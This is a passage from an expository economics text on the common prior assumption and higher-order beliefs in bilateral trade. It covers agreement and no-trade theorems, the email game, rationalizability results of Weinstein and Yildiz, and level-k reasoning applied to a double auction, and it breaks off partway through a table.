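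Still, more than one probability may be reasonable even though some are not. Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability, the standard account in economics, requires a person's choices to be consistent. Two buyers with the same information can both satisfy it even if one thinks there is a 60 percent chance that C is 60 and the other thinks the chance is 30 percent. Aumann accepts that the common prior is the one part of his 1987 model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. He suggests that Savage might have welcomed a further axiom, under which risk-averse people with the same information never bet against each other if their rationality is common knowledge. But anyone who doubts the doctrine will doubt this axiom for the same reason.

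Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports that Morris found most justifications for the assumption to be pragmatic. They explain why it is useful to economists, not why rational people must satisfy it. Hédoin adds a difficulty specific to games. Suppose there were a correct rule for turning information into probabilities, such as treating costs of 20 and 60 as equally likely until evidence favours one of them. The seller could use the rule to predict the buyer's beliefs only if she thought he followed it too. That is itself a belief about his beliefs, and she may have little reason to hold it if he is a stranger.

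Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, defends the common prior assumption by considering where priors come from, such as a person's genes or upbringing. If the buyer and seller agree about how each of them came to have a prior, neither can easily claim that their own is more reliable just because it is theirs. This argument is stronger than an appeal to consistency, but it requires the traders to agree about where their priors came from, and strangers usually know nothing about the origins of each other's.

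### The missing earlier stage

Card players all have the same information before the cards are dealt, but most buyers and sellers were never in that position. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, therefore asks what the common prior is supposed to represent.

The prior could be a belief that the traders actually held at some earlier time. Whether they held the same belief is then a question about their history, which rationality does not settle. Alternatively, the type space could be only a notation for the traders' present belief hierarchies. Gul argues that an earlier stage then has no meaning, so we cannot tell what we would be accepting by assuming a common prior.

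The 19 equally likely draws that represented case 2 of the two-price game illustrate the problem. They give a probability of 4/19 to seller M, who has found out the buyer's true value, and 15/19 to seller N, who has not. But there was never an actual draw that could have made M into N. N exists only in the buyer's imagination, and no one in the game assigns a probability of 4/19 to anything.

Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. According to Hédoin, he pointed out that axioms often concern artificial situations that never occur. He then considered a family of situations that includes the present one and every situation that results from taking information away from one or more players. If players with the same information always have the same probabilities and update by conditioning, a common prior must exist. The proof removes all private information, which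 leaves everyone with the same distribution, and then returns the information to one player at a time.

Hédoin calls this defence tautological, because it assumes that only information can explain a difference in probabilities. The defence does show that the traders need not have shared an actual past. But it still requires that the same information leads to the same beliefs, and that it makes sense to ask what a trader would believe with less information. A seller can probably say what she would believe about the buyer's value if she did not know her own cost, but it is much harder for her to say what she would believe if she had never bought or sold anything.

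### Why people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

One way to judge the common prior assumption is by its consequences, such as Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. If two people have a common prior, and the probability each now gives to an event A is common knowledge, then the two probabilities are equal, even if they rest on quite different information.

To prove this, let E be the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's information divides E into pieces, one for each thing he or she might have learned. If it is common knowledge that this person gives A a probability of q, then the probability of A given each piece is q, so the probability of A given E is also q. The second person's information divides E into different pieces. If the probability of A given each of those is r, then the probability of A given E is also r. Under a common prior,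 A has only one probability given E, so q = r.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's result, and both change their answer to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other has tossed the coin, each can infer less from the other's number, because three heads in four tosses also lead to 2/3. They may then have to revise their answers and announce them again, and Aumann concludes that they will continue until the answers are equal.

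Two people can still disagree when each knows the other's probability. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is drawn at random. Ann learns only whether it is above 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Ann thinks there is a 1/2 chance that it is 1 or 4, and Bob thinks there is a 1/3 chance. Each can work out the other's probability. But Bob thinks the number might be 3, in which case Ann would think it might be 4 and would not know his probability. Their disagreement can persist because Bob is unsure whether Ann knows his probability.

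The theorem hardly restricts what the traders can believe in the double auction. The seller knows whether C is 60 and the buyer does not, so the seller's probability for that event is not common knowledge and the two can disagree about it. They also never announce their probabilities, and the game ends after each names one price.

The theorem matters more for whether the assumption is plausible in general. People who seem rational often disagree in public, and Morris thought this was perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. Aumann noted in 1976 that such disagreements might count as evidence against the Harsanyi doctrine. He did not find the evidence conclusive, because people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating probabilities.

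That reply defends the common prior as an ideal but does not help an economist predict what people will do. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, showed that letting players make errors in processing information is equivalent to letting their priors differ. A seller who thinks the buyer misreads evidence therefore faces much the same problem as one who thinks the buyer started with a different prior.

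### Looking for a common prior in present beliefs

In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) respond to Gul by explaining what a common prior implies about present beliefs, without mentioning an earlier stage. Their example, taken from Gul, is easy to turn into a trade.

Suppose the buyer knows whether his value V is 60 or 100. The seller does not know, and can be one of two types. One type thinks there is a 40 percent chance that V is 100, and the other thinks the chance is 50 percent. Whatever his value, the buyer considers the two types of seller equally likely. All of this is common knowledge.

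No common prior fits these beliefs. As in the earlier example with two costs and two values, the buyer's belief does not vary with his type, so under a common prior the seller's belief could not vary with hers, but it does. The agreement theorem is not enough to show this conflict, because both traders' probabilities are common knowledge only for an event that is certain to happen.

A disagreement appears when we ask about an average instead of a probability. Imagine a ticket that pays the following amounts:

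| | Seller thinks V = 100 has a 40% chance | Seller thinks V = 100 has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| V = 100 | 0 | 22 |
| V = 60 | 20 | 2 |

A buyer with either value expects the ticket to pay 11, the average of the two numbers in his row. The first seller expects it to pay 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12, and the second also expects 12. It is therefore common knowledge that the buyer expects 11 and the seller expects 12. If the buyer sold the seller the ticket for 11.50, each would expect to gain 0.50.

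Bonanno and Nehring proved that, with finitely many states, two people have no such disagreement exactly when they share a common prior in a weak sense, which allows the prior to give the actual state a probability of zero. A stronger form also requires that their beliefs contain no errors and that they commonly believe this. Lipman credits Feinberg (2000) with a similar equivalence between a common prior and the absence of commonly known disagreement. Samet's test, which alternates between the traders' expectations, detects the same kind of inconsistency.

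Not all of the results carry over to infinite models. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* includes examples in which people could not agree to a trade before receiving their information but do agree to one afterwards.

Gul's objection therefore fails in one respect. A common prior does have a meaning for two strangers with no shared past. It means that there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. But this gives them no reason to think that they have a common prior. To design such a bet, somebody would have to know every type that either trader considers possible. Lipman's result on finite orders also implies that no questionnaire that stopped after a fixed number of layers of beliefs could establish that a common prior exists.

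### Trade on information alone

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published the best-known no-trade theorem in 1982. It concerns people whose only reason to trade is that they have received different information. *Events Concerning Knowledge* explains that Milgrom and Stokey derived it from the agreement theorem.

Suppose an object is worth the same amount, W, to two risk-neutral traders. Neither knows W, but each has some private evidence about it. They trade at a fixed price p if both accept. The seller then gains p − W and the buyer gains W − p, so their gains add up to zero.

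Morris and Skiadas (2000), in *Rationalizable Trade*, give a short proof that traders with a common prior never make this kind of trade in equilibrium. Each trader accepts only if their average gain is positive over the cases in which the other also accepts. So if they ever trade, both must have a positive average gain over the cases in which both accept. With a common prior, they give these cases the same probabilities, so their average gains must sum to zero and cannot both be positive.

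The proof fails when the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. In the double auction, the two gains add up to V − C instead of zero, so both traders can gain when V exceeds C, and the theorem does not rule out a trade. In the linear equilibrium, for example, the traders share a common prior and still trade whenever V is at least C + 1/4.

Hédoin treats the theorem as evidence against common priors, since people do seem to trade financial assets because their opinions differ. But the theorem also requires the gains from trade to be common knowledge, and Lipman shows that knowledge up to a high finite order is not enough. In his common-prior version of the example with an asset worth 1 or 2, both players know up to any chosen order that they expect to gain from a trade, but this is not common knowledge. Lipman points out that this failure of the theorem and its failure under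 different priors are the same result, because his construction turns one into the other.

### Speculation without equilibrium

The proof also assumes that the traders are in equilibrium. Morris and Skiadas drop this assumption and ask when a trade is rationalizable, which does not require the traders' beliefs about each other's decisions to be correct.

In their first example, two players each receive a card from a shuffled deck and can put $10 into a pot or walk away. If both put money in, they compare cards. Player 1 takes the pot if the colours match, and otherwise player 2 does. One player's gain is the other's loss. The players have a common prior because both know what is in the deck, and in equilibrium neither bets.

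But suppose player 1 has a black card and believes that player 2 bets only on black. She expects to win, so she bets. Player 2 has a reason to bet only on black if he believes that player 1 bets only on red. She has a reason to bet only on red if she believes that he also bets only on red, and he has a reason to do that if he believes that she bets only on black, which is where the loop began. Each belief in the loop attributes a best reply to the other player, so betting is rationalizable for both.

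In the second example, which has no such loop, each player has an envelope that contains between $1 and $10, looks inside, and may offer to swap. A player with $10 will refuse. A player with $9 could gain only from someone with $10, who will refuse, so this player refuses too. The same reasoning continues down to $1, and nobody offers to swap.

Morris and Skiadas proved that this difference is general when each player has finitely many possible signals, such as cards or amounts. Their condition uses a sequence of signal pairs, starting with one at which player 1 would gain from trade. The next pair changes only player 1's signal, so that player 2 would gain. The pair after that changes only player 2's signal, so that player 1 would gain again, and the sequence continues to alternate in this way. Trade is rationalizable exactly when some such sequence returns to its starting pair and, at each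 step, the player who would gain considers that pair possible.

With the cards, the sequence goes from black and black to red and black, red and red, black and red, and back to black and black. With the envelopes, each change needs a larger amount than the one before, so the sequence can never return to its start. If the amounts had no upper limit, the sequence could continue forever, and swapping could be rationalizable again.

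The condition depends only on the signs of the gains and on which pairs of signals each player thinks possible. The players' exact probabilities make no difference, so it does not matter whether they have a common prior. A pair of signals at which both players gain, as they do at a fixed price between C and V, satisfies the condition by itself.

The result assumes that a player who expects no gain refuses to trade, perhaps because making an offer has a small cost. It also lets a player's guess about the opponent depend on the signal the player sees. Morris and Skiadas give an example in which trade becomes impossible if each player must choose one guess before seeing a signal. But in the card game, betting remains rationalizable under this requirement.

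The assumption of equilibrium is hard to justify for two strangers who meet once, since neither has had a chance to learn how the other plays. A common prior would not be enough to keep them from taking the card bet.

### Does anything go without it?

Aumann's 1987 paper also defends common priors on practical grounds. Economists want to study the effects of information, and they can isolate those effects if only information can cause beliefs to differ. Without the assumption, he argues, the theory predicts very little.

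He describes a game in which one player wins whatever the other loses. Each player has one safe action, and if both choose it, the first wins 1 from the second. In standard theory, there is a strong case for this pair of actions. The players can instead choose among riskier actions, with 9 at stake. If their priors may differ, each can think they have a two-thirds chance of winning the 9 and a one-third chance of losing it. Both then expect to gain 3, although their gains always add up to zero, and neither wants to change action.

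Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* quotes a stronger version of this complaint from Samuelson (2004), that differing priors are "capable of generating virtually any outcome". *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim and looks for substantial results that hold without a common prior. The envelope game already provides one, since whatever the players' priors are, nobody offers to swap.

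The practical argument is also weak for the double auction, because it has so many equilibria that assuming a common prior barely narrows the seller's choice of ask.

### Traders who share data

People who begin with different probabilities may come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. Aumann recalls that Savage liked to make this point about all "reasonable" priors. *Learning under Diverse World Views* describes the usual conclusion that disagreements due to different priors should be temporary because the data eventually swamp the prior.

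Liang accepts that this may happen in the long run and asks what we can predict before it does. In the model described earlier, traders share data but may use different rules for turning it into beliefs, as long as the rules are reasonable. If the only reasonable rule is a Bayesian one, the traders in effect have a common prior.

Liang considers the sale of a good whose worth neither side knows. Each attribute of a good is a number between −1 and 1, and a good is valuable if all its attributes fall within certain ranges, which the players do not know. Past goods rule out some possible ranges. If the seller's good is valuable under some of the remaining possibilities and worthless under others, one player can reasonably think that it is valuable while the other thinks that it is worthless. This is less likely when there are more past goods and more likely when goods have more attributes.

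More data does not always produce agreement. If the set of reasonable rules is too large, some rule may still give a very different answer after any finite number of observations. Liang also cites work showing that people's beliefs about a fact can converge while their beliefs about each other's beliefs do not. A seller in a double auction would then still be unsure what the buyer believes, which is the more important question for the seller.

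The approach can replace the common prior in the two-price game. Suppose a trade journal has published the costs of ten comparable sellers, six of which were 60. One buyer starts as if he had seen one seller with each cost, so he puts the chance that C is 60 at 7/12, or 58 percent. Another starts as if he had seen one high-cost seller and four low-cost ones, so he puts it at 7/15, or 47 percent. If both buyers have a value of 100, the first should bid 80 whatever low-cost sellers do, but the second might bid 40. A low-cost seller who considers both starting points reasonable cannot tell which bid to expect.

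If the journal had published 100 costs, 60 of them high, the two buyers would put the chance of a high cost at 60 and 58 percent. Both would bid 80 if their value V was 100. A low-cost seller who thought V was probably 100 should then ask 80, whichever buyer she faced.

For this to work between strangers, the buyer must have read the journal and must regard this seller as comparable to the sellers in it, and the seller must be sure of both. Hédoin suggests that people might have such grounds for sharing a prior when it is common knowledge that they belong to the same community. Two dealers in the same trade may have these grounds, but a person selling an heirloom to a passer-by probably does not.

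## How much do distant layers of belief change the offer?

A seller can rarely know much about the buyer's beliefs beyond the first few orders. In one version of the double auction, this hardly matters because each order of belief affects the offer only a third as much as the one before. But in the two-price game, a belief at any order can double or halve the best ask.

### Weights by order of belief

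When traders can name any price, a seller who expects bids spread uniformly up to B asks (2C + B)/3, and a buyer who expects asks spread uniformly upward from A bids (2V + A)/3. Substituting each formula into the other shows how much each order of belief affects the offer.

Suppose every trader, real or imagined, has a uniform belief about the other's cost or value. Let V₁ be the highest value the seller thinks possible, C₂ the lowest cost she thinks the buyer thinks possible, V₃ the highest value she thinks he thinks she thinks possible, and so on. The subscript is the order of the belief.

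The highest bid she expects comes from a buyer with the value V₁, so B is (2V₁ + A)/3. The lowest ask that this buyer expects comes from a seller with the cost C₂, so A is two thirds of C₂ plus a third of the highest bid he thinks she expects. Continuing in this way gives

a = (2/3)C + (2/9)V₁ + (2/27)C₂ + (2/81)V₃ + (2/243)C₄ + …

The weights add up to 1, so the ask is a weighted average of the seller's cost and all these endpoints.

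| Order | Endpoint | Weight | Combined weight of all later orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Her own cost | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | Highest value | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 2 | Lowest cost | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| 3 | Highest value | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 4 | Lowest cost | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 5 | Highest value | 0.003 | 0.001 |

If all costs and values lie between 0 and 1, the last column also gives the most that later orders can change the ask. A seller who is sure of the first four orders therefore knows her best ask to within 0.004.

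For example, suppose a seller has a cost of 0.4 and thinks values run up to 0.8, and all beliefs from the third order on are uniform between 0 and 1. If she thinks the buyer believes that costs start at 0, she should ask 0.472. If she thinks he believes they start at 0.3, she should ask 0.494. If he actually believes they start at 0.3 but she asks 0.472, she loses only about 1.4 percent of her expected payoff.

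This calculation, like the two-price game, is an illustration and does not come from the literature. It requires every offer to lie within the range where the other side's offers are uniformly distributed. Suppose the seller thought that values ran up to 1. For a buyer whose value is 1 and who believes costs start at 0.3, the formula would give a bid of 0.817. But this buyer thinks that sellers expect no bid above 0.75, so sellers with costs above 0.75 have no reason to follow the formula. If they ask prices equal to their costs instead, the buyer's best bid is about 0.767.

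The effect also fades when the ask and the bid have different weights in the price. A change in the highest bid moves the best ask by α/(1 + α) times as much, and a change in the lowest ask moves the best bid by (1 − α)/(2 − α) times as much. The product of these two fractions is largest at α = 1/2, where it is 1/9, so distant beliefs matter most under the equal weighting used here.

### Confident traders match each other

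The weights fall because a seller who is very unsure of the bid adjusts her ask only slightly when the bid she expects changes. A more confident seller adjusts her ask more. For example, suppose her cost is 0.25 and she expects a bid between 0.6 and 0.8. This range is too narrow for the formula to apply, and her best ask is 0.6, the lowest bid she expects. If the whole range moves up by 0.1, her ask also rises by 0.1, but it would rise by only 0.033 if the range were wide enough for the formula to apply.

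If the seller expects bids to be uniformly distributed, she should ask the lowest bid she expects whenever the range of bids is narrower than twice her profit at that price. Here the range is 0.2 wide and her profit would be 0.35. By the same reasoning, a buyer who expects a narrow enough range of asks should bid the highest of them. When the ranges are this narrow at every order of belief, a change in a distant belief can change the seller's ask by the same amount.

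In the two-price game, a seller with a cost of 20 who is sure of the bid matches it, so a change of 40 in the bid she expects changes her ask by 40. She may respond more strongly when she is unsure. If the probability she gives to a bid of 80 rises from 49 to 51 percent, the average bid she expects rises by only 0.8, but her best ask still rises by 40.

### A condition under which distant beliefs fade

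Weinstein and Yildiz (2002), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, generalize this comparison into a condition they call global stability under uncertainty. They measure the distance between two beliefs by the average shift in the other players' expected actions needed to turn one belief into the other. The condition holds if, for some constant b below 1, a player's best reply never changes by more than b times that distance.

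They proved that beliefs beyond order k can then change a player's equilibrium action by at most bᵏ times a constant. If two types agree on the first k orders, they can disagree about the other player's beliefs only from order k onward. That disagreement changes their own action by at most b times as much as it changes the other player's. Each further order of agreement therefore multiplies the maximum difference by b.

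Their leading example is a market with two firms that choose how much to produce without knowing the strength of demand, θ. The price is θ minus total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm should produce half of the θ it expects, minus half of the output it expects from its rival. Its output is then

(1/2) × its expectation of θ − (1/4) × its expectation of the rival's expectation + (1/8) × the next expectation − …

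The signs alternate because a firm that expects more output from its rival produces less. In the double auction, the signs are all positive because a trader who expects a higher offer from the other side makes a higher offer too.

The weights can also grow. In another example from the same paper, each player's best action is an unknown number plus b times the other's action, and the kth-order expectation has a weight of bᵏ⁻¹. If b is 2, the tenth-order expectation has 512 times the weight of the first.

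The double auction does not satisfy global stability in general. Weinstein and Yildiz also proved that if global stability holds and best replies are always unique, each type has only one rationalizable action. But if it is common knowledge that the cost is 20 and the value is 100, a seller who can name any price has many rationalizable asks. In the calculation with the weights, the effect of distant layers fades because of the wide uniform beliefs, not the trading rule alone.

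A small change in the game can also remove the protection. In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz study the same kind of market with many firms. If four rivals each increase their output by one unit, a firm's best output falls by two units, so reactions can grow from one order to the next. They show that with enough firms, an economist cannot rule out any output up to a monopolist's output. This holds even if the economist knows which equilibrium the firms play, the firms know the exact payoffs up to any chosen finite order, and it is common knowledge that the payoffs are very close to these.

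### The email game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) is the classic demonstration that distant beliefs can matter. Two players want to coordinate, but at first only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Even if both come to know which game it is, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many layers, they can behave very differently from players for whom it is common knowledge.

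His idea carries over to the two-price game. Suppose it is common knowledge that V is 100, while C is 20 or 60 with equal probability. If C is 20, the seller's computer automatically sends the buyer a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The traders then see how many messages their own computers have sent and received, and name their prices:

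- A seller with a cost of 60 asks 80, because this is dominant.
- A buyer who has received nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that C is 60, since a lost message is only half as likely. He bids 80.
- A seller with a cost of 20 who has received no confirmation thinks there is a two-thirds chance that her message was lost and a one-third chance that his reply was. In the first case he bids 80, so she asks 80.
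- A buyer who has received one message, but no answer to his confirmation, thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the confirmation was lost. In that case she asks 80, so he bids 80.

The same argument holds for any number of messages. After a hundred messages, both traders know that C is 20, both know that the other knows it, and so on for about a hundred orders. Each trader still has only one rationalizable offer, 80. If C = 20 and V = 100 were common knowledge, 40 would be rationalizable too.

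In a second version, the roles are reversed. It is common knowledge that C is 20, and the seller learns from the messages that V is 100 and not 60. A buyer with a value of 60 bids 40, a seller who has received no messages asks 40, and the same steps make 40 the only rational offer for everyone. After a hundred messages, the traders in the two versions know almost the same things about C and V, but they trade at 80 in the first version and at 40 in the second.

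A more reliable connection does not help. However rarely messages get lost, a trader still waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message was lost than that the reply was, and in the two-price game any probability above one half is enough.

### How a small doubt can select any rationalizable offer

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, showed that distant orders of belief can change what players do in many games besides the email game. Their theorem covers games with finitely many actions in which each action is strictly dominant for some possible payoffs. For any type from a finite type space, any action that is rationalizable for it, and any number k, there is another type with almost the same first k orders of belief for which that action is the only rationalizable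 one.

In outline, the proof starts with an action that is a player's only best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. It then replaces each action the other player might take with a type for whom that action is dominant. The first player's first-order belief about payoffs can stay the same, but that player can now hold only one belief about the other's action, and so has only one best reply. Repeating the replacement one order further out each time leaves more and more orders of belief unchanged.

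Weinstein and Yildiz proved that types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense set, so every type is arbitrarily close to one of them. Closeness, as before, gives little weight to high orders of belief. A type with several rationalizable actions therefore lies on the boundary of this set. Common knowledge that C is 20 and V is 100 is an example. Some hierarchies arbitrarily close to it have 80 as their only best offer, and others just as close have 40.

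The theorem limits what economists can predict by choosing among equilibria. Even if a selection rule picks the equilibrium at 80 under common knowledge, an economist who can observe only finitely many orders of belief cannot rule out that 40 is the traders' only rationalizable offer. Weinstein and Yildiz showed that a prediction of this kind survives small changes in beliefs only if it is true of every rationalizable action. Assuming a common prior does not remove this limit, because the nearby types can come from finite models that have one.

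Strictly, the two-price game does not meet the theorem's conditions. No cost makes an ask of 40 dominant, because a seller who faces a bid of 80 always earns more by asking 80. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, proved a more general version that covers this game. He starts with a list of the actions that are dominant for some payoffs, then repeatedly adds actions that are the only best reply to a belief about those already listed, until there are none left to add. An ask of 80 and a bid of 40 are on the list from the start. An ask of 40 is a low-cost seller's only best reply to a bid of 40, and a bid of 80 is a high-value buyer's only best reply to an ask of 80, so the second step adds these two offers. A later *Erratum* corrects a definition in the theorem, but the correction makes no difference here because the list contains every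 action.

Penta gives an example in which two people each propose an amount of a public good (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1) and receive the average of their proposals. Both want the same amount but may not know what it is. If both want 1/2 and this is common knowledge, the obvious solution is for both to propose 1/2, but all five proposals are rationalizable. Small changes in distant beliefs can select any rationalizable proposal, even though only 0 and 1 are ever dominant.

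Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem also allows players to be unsure of their own payoffs, unlike traders who know their own cost or value. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, says that assuming players have no information about payoffs is unnatural in many settings, and he characterises the robust predictions without that assumption. The cases in the two-price game show that the best offer can still depend on higher-order beliefs when all traders know their own cost or value.

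When traders can name any price, no ask below the top of the range is strictly dominant, because once a seller's ask exceeds the bid, the sale is lost and the size of the gap doesn't matter to her. But a single belief about a fixed ask, even far up the chain of beliefs, can determine the price. Suppose that C is 0.2, V is 0.8, and far up the chain there is a seller whose employer has fixed her ask at 0.7. A buyer who is sure he faces her bids 0.7, a seller who is sure she faces that buyer asks 0.7, and so on down to the actual seller, who also asks 0.7. If the fixed ask were 0.3, the actual seller would ask 0.3.

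### Dealers and decentralised trade

A lack of common knowledge can affect whether people trade, as well as the price. Shin (1996), in *Comparing the Robustness of Trading Systems to Higher-Order Uncertainty*, compares a decentralised market with a dealership market, in which people trade through dealers. When it is common knowledge what each trader owns, the two markets produce virtually the same outcomes. When traders have different information, the dealership market has more trade, and goods there end up with the right people in most situations.

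Shin traces the decentralised market's poor performance to higher-order uncertainty. Traders may know that a trade would benefit them both, and perhaps know that they both know it, but still fail to trade efficiently because this is not common knowledge. The seller in the two-price game lost a sale in a similar way when she wrongly thought the buyer knew that she knew his value. Shin's result shows that two trading systems can perform equally well under common knowledge and differ without it. The result is about equilibrium in a theoretical model, so it does not show how much trade real markets lose to higher-order uncertainty.

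### What rationality alone predicts

An economist could avoid guessing at distant beliefs by assuming only that both traders are rational and that this is common knowledge. In the standard double auction, with costs and values uniform between 0 and 1, that assumption rules out very little.

Any offer that a trader makes in an equilibrium is rationalizable. Every price x between a seller's cost and 1 has a one-price equilibrium, because asking x and bidding x are best responses to each other. Almost every ask above the seller's cost is therefore rationalizable.

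In an equilibrium, both traders would at least have the same x in mind, but rationality alone does not require this. A seller with a cost of 0 can ask 0.9 while a buyer with a value of 1 bids 0.1, even though both are rational and know the distributions of costs and values. They do not trade, so they lose the largest gain that any pair could make.

Rationality rules out more in a first-price auction, where buyers submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. *Rationalizable bidding in first-price auctions* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2003) assumes that bidders expect any positive bid to have some chance of winning, that they are certain their opponents are rational and expect the same, and so on. It does not assume that bidders predict each other's bids correctly.

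In their example, two bidders have independent values that are uniform between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids half their value, so a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids 0.25. To find which other bids are rational for her, suppose first that her rival bids almost his full value, the worst she can expect from a rational opponent. A bid of 0.25 still wins about a quarter of the time and gains 0.25 when it does, so she can expect at least 0.0625. A bid of b earns at most 0.5 − b, so any bid above 0.4375 earns less than 0.0625 and is irrational.

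Repeating this argument lowers the limit only a little. Every positive bid below the equilibrium bid remains rationalizable, as do some bids above it. For this bidder, those include every bid up to 0.375. Battigalli and Siniscalchi conclude that introspection alone does not justify equilibrium analysis in these auctions.

The auction has an upper limit on bids because a bidder can always count on some profit. Her rival may have a low value, and then he will not bid much. A seller in the double auction has no guaranteed profit that would rule out a very high ask, because even a buyer with a value of 1 might rationally bid 0.05.

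With enough competition, rationality can determine bids almost completely. Dekel and Wolinsky (2003), in *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*, study auctions with a fixed, finite list of possible values and bids. If there are enough bidders and all values are sufficiently likely, the only bid that survives their elimination of dominated bids is the highest one below the bidder's value. A bidder with many rivals who value the object as highly as she does gains by outbidding them, even by one bid increment. The result does not require common knowledge of the exact distribution of values. In bilateral trade, the buyer has no rival who could win the object by outbidding him.

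Experience may narrow the range of offers, but Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that auctions are a poor setting for learning. Bidders would have to play similar auctions repeatedly against different opponents, and they usually see the bids but not the information behind them. Likewise, in a double auction, a seller who sees a bid of 0.4 cannot tell whether the buyer had a low value or expected a low ask.

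### Can the seller ignore far-fetched beliefs?

In the game with uniform beliefs, the seller can ignore everything beyond the fourth order of belief, since it moves her ask by at most 0.004. For this game, one could object that results which depend on more distant layers have no practical importance, especially as nobody exchanges a hundred confirmations before naming a price.

In the two-price game, ordinary circumstances, such as old accounts or a lie that the buyer thinks has worked, can change the seller's best ask through second- and third-order beliefs. The objection that higher-order beliefs are far-fetched applies better to beliefs at the hundredth order.

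Weinstein and Yildiz discuss a version of the objection in which the traders' information comes from a known random process. An economist might think it equally likely that C = 20 and V = 100 are common knowledge, that the traders are exchanging messages about C, or that they are exchanging messages about V. If half of all messages get lost, long exchanges are rare, so when the economist learns that the traders know both numbers up to the tenth order, the probability of common knowledge is more than 99 percent. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that the economist can then make sharper predictions by choosing among the equilibria under common knowledge.

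They reply that many situations have no such earlier stage, and Gul criticized the common prior on the same grounds. Without that stage, no process produces a given hierarchy more or less often, so it makes no sense to dismiss one as rare.

Even with a known process, rare events can affect the offers. In a version of the message game about C, the probability that C is 60 is 1 percent instead of 50 percent, and only one message in 200 gets lost. A buyer who has received nothing still thinks there is a 67 percent chance that C is 60, so he bids 80. A seller with a cost of 20 who is waiting for a confirmation thinks the chance that her message was lost is slightly above 50 percent, so she asks 80. The rest of the argument is the same as before, so both traders always offer 80, although C is 20 in 99 percent of cases and they usually exchange many messages about it. If instead there is a 1 percent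 chance that V is 60, both offer 40 by the same reasoning.

This works in both directions because each trader follows the more likely offer. Weinstein and Yildiz contrast their approach with that of Kajii and Morris, who require the original situation to keep a high prior probability. Under that requirement, small doubts can select the safer of the two outcomes in Weinstein and Yildiz's version of the email game, but not the riskier one.

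The same can happen in the two-price game if the low cost is 30 instead of 20. The seller then asks 40 only if she thinks a bid of 40 is more than two-thirds likely. A small chance that C is 60 can still lead to offers of 80 throughout the chain. But a small chance that V is 60 can no longer lead to offers of 40 throughout the chain, because a seller whose last message went unanswered is only slightly more than 50 percent sure that the buyer did not receive it.

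## Do inexperienced traders reason through these layers?

Li calls the many-level reasoning behind the double auction "fantastical" and expects it to be beyond many participants. Li also says that inexperienced traders are unlikely to find an equilibrium from first principles. Yet in several laboratory experiments, people's offers have resembled the linear equilibrium. Either people reason further than Li expects, or something simpler leads them to similar offers.

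### Level-k reasoning

Economists often model limited reasoning by starting from a naive picture of the other trader, called level 0. A level-1 trader makes the best offer against level 0, a level-2 trader makes the best offer against level 1, and so on. Traders above level 0 understand the rules and maximise their expected payoffs, but they rely on an oversimplified model of the other side. Level 0 exists mainly in other traders' minds, and according to Crawford, experimenters usually estimate that few or no real people are at that level.

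Crawford applies the model to the standard double auction, with C and V uniform between 0 and 1. Level-0 offers are random and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the trader's cost or value. The earlier formulas for uniform expectations, (2C + B)/3 for the seller and (2V + A)/3 for the buyer, then give the next two levels:

- A level-1 seller expects bids of up to 1, so she asks 2C/3 + 1/3. A level-1 buyer expects asks from 0 upward, so he bids 2V/3.
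- Level-1 bids go no higher than 2/3, so a level-2 seller asks 2C/3 + 2/9. Level-1 asks start at 1/3, so a level-2 buyer bids 2V/3 + 1/9.

The table continues the calculation for one seller and one buyer.

| Level | Ask if C = 0.25 | Bid if V = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| Linear equilibrium | 0.417 | 0.583 |

The asks alternate above and below the equilibrium ask, and each is a third as far from it as the one before, because the seller changes her ask by a third of any change in the highest bid she expects. Further reasoning soon adds little to her earnings. Against buyers who follow the linear equilibrium, the level-1 seller in the table earns about 6 percent less than she could, and the level-2 seller falls short by less than 1 percent.

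Each level uses one more order of belief than the level below. A level-1 seller's ask does not depend on how likely each value of V is. A level-2 seller uses her first-order belief, because she needs to know how often level-1 buyers have each value. A level-3 seller also uses her second-order belief, because a level-2 buyer's bid depends on what he believes about her cost. A level-k trader always has a definite belief about the other's offers, though it may be wrong, whereas the traders with finite depth in Kets's model have no belief about some distinctions.

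Small differences in the offers have a large effect on how often people trade. The next table shows the pair's expected gains if all traders follow the formulas above, and compares them with the 1/6 they would gain if every beneficial trade took place.

| Traders | They trade if V exceeds C by at least | Chance of a trade | Expected gains | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 | 50% |
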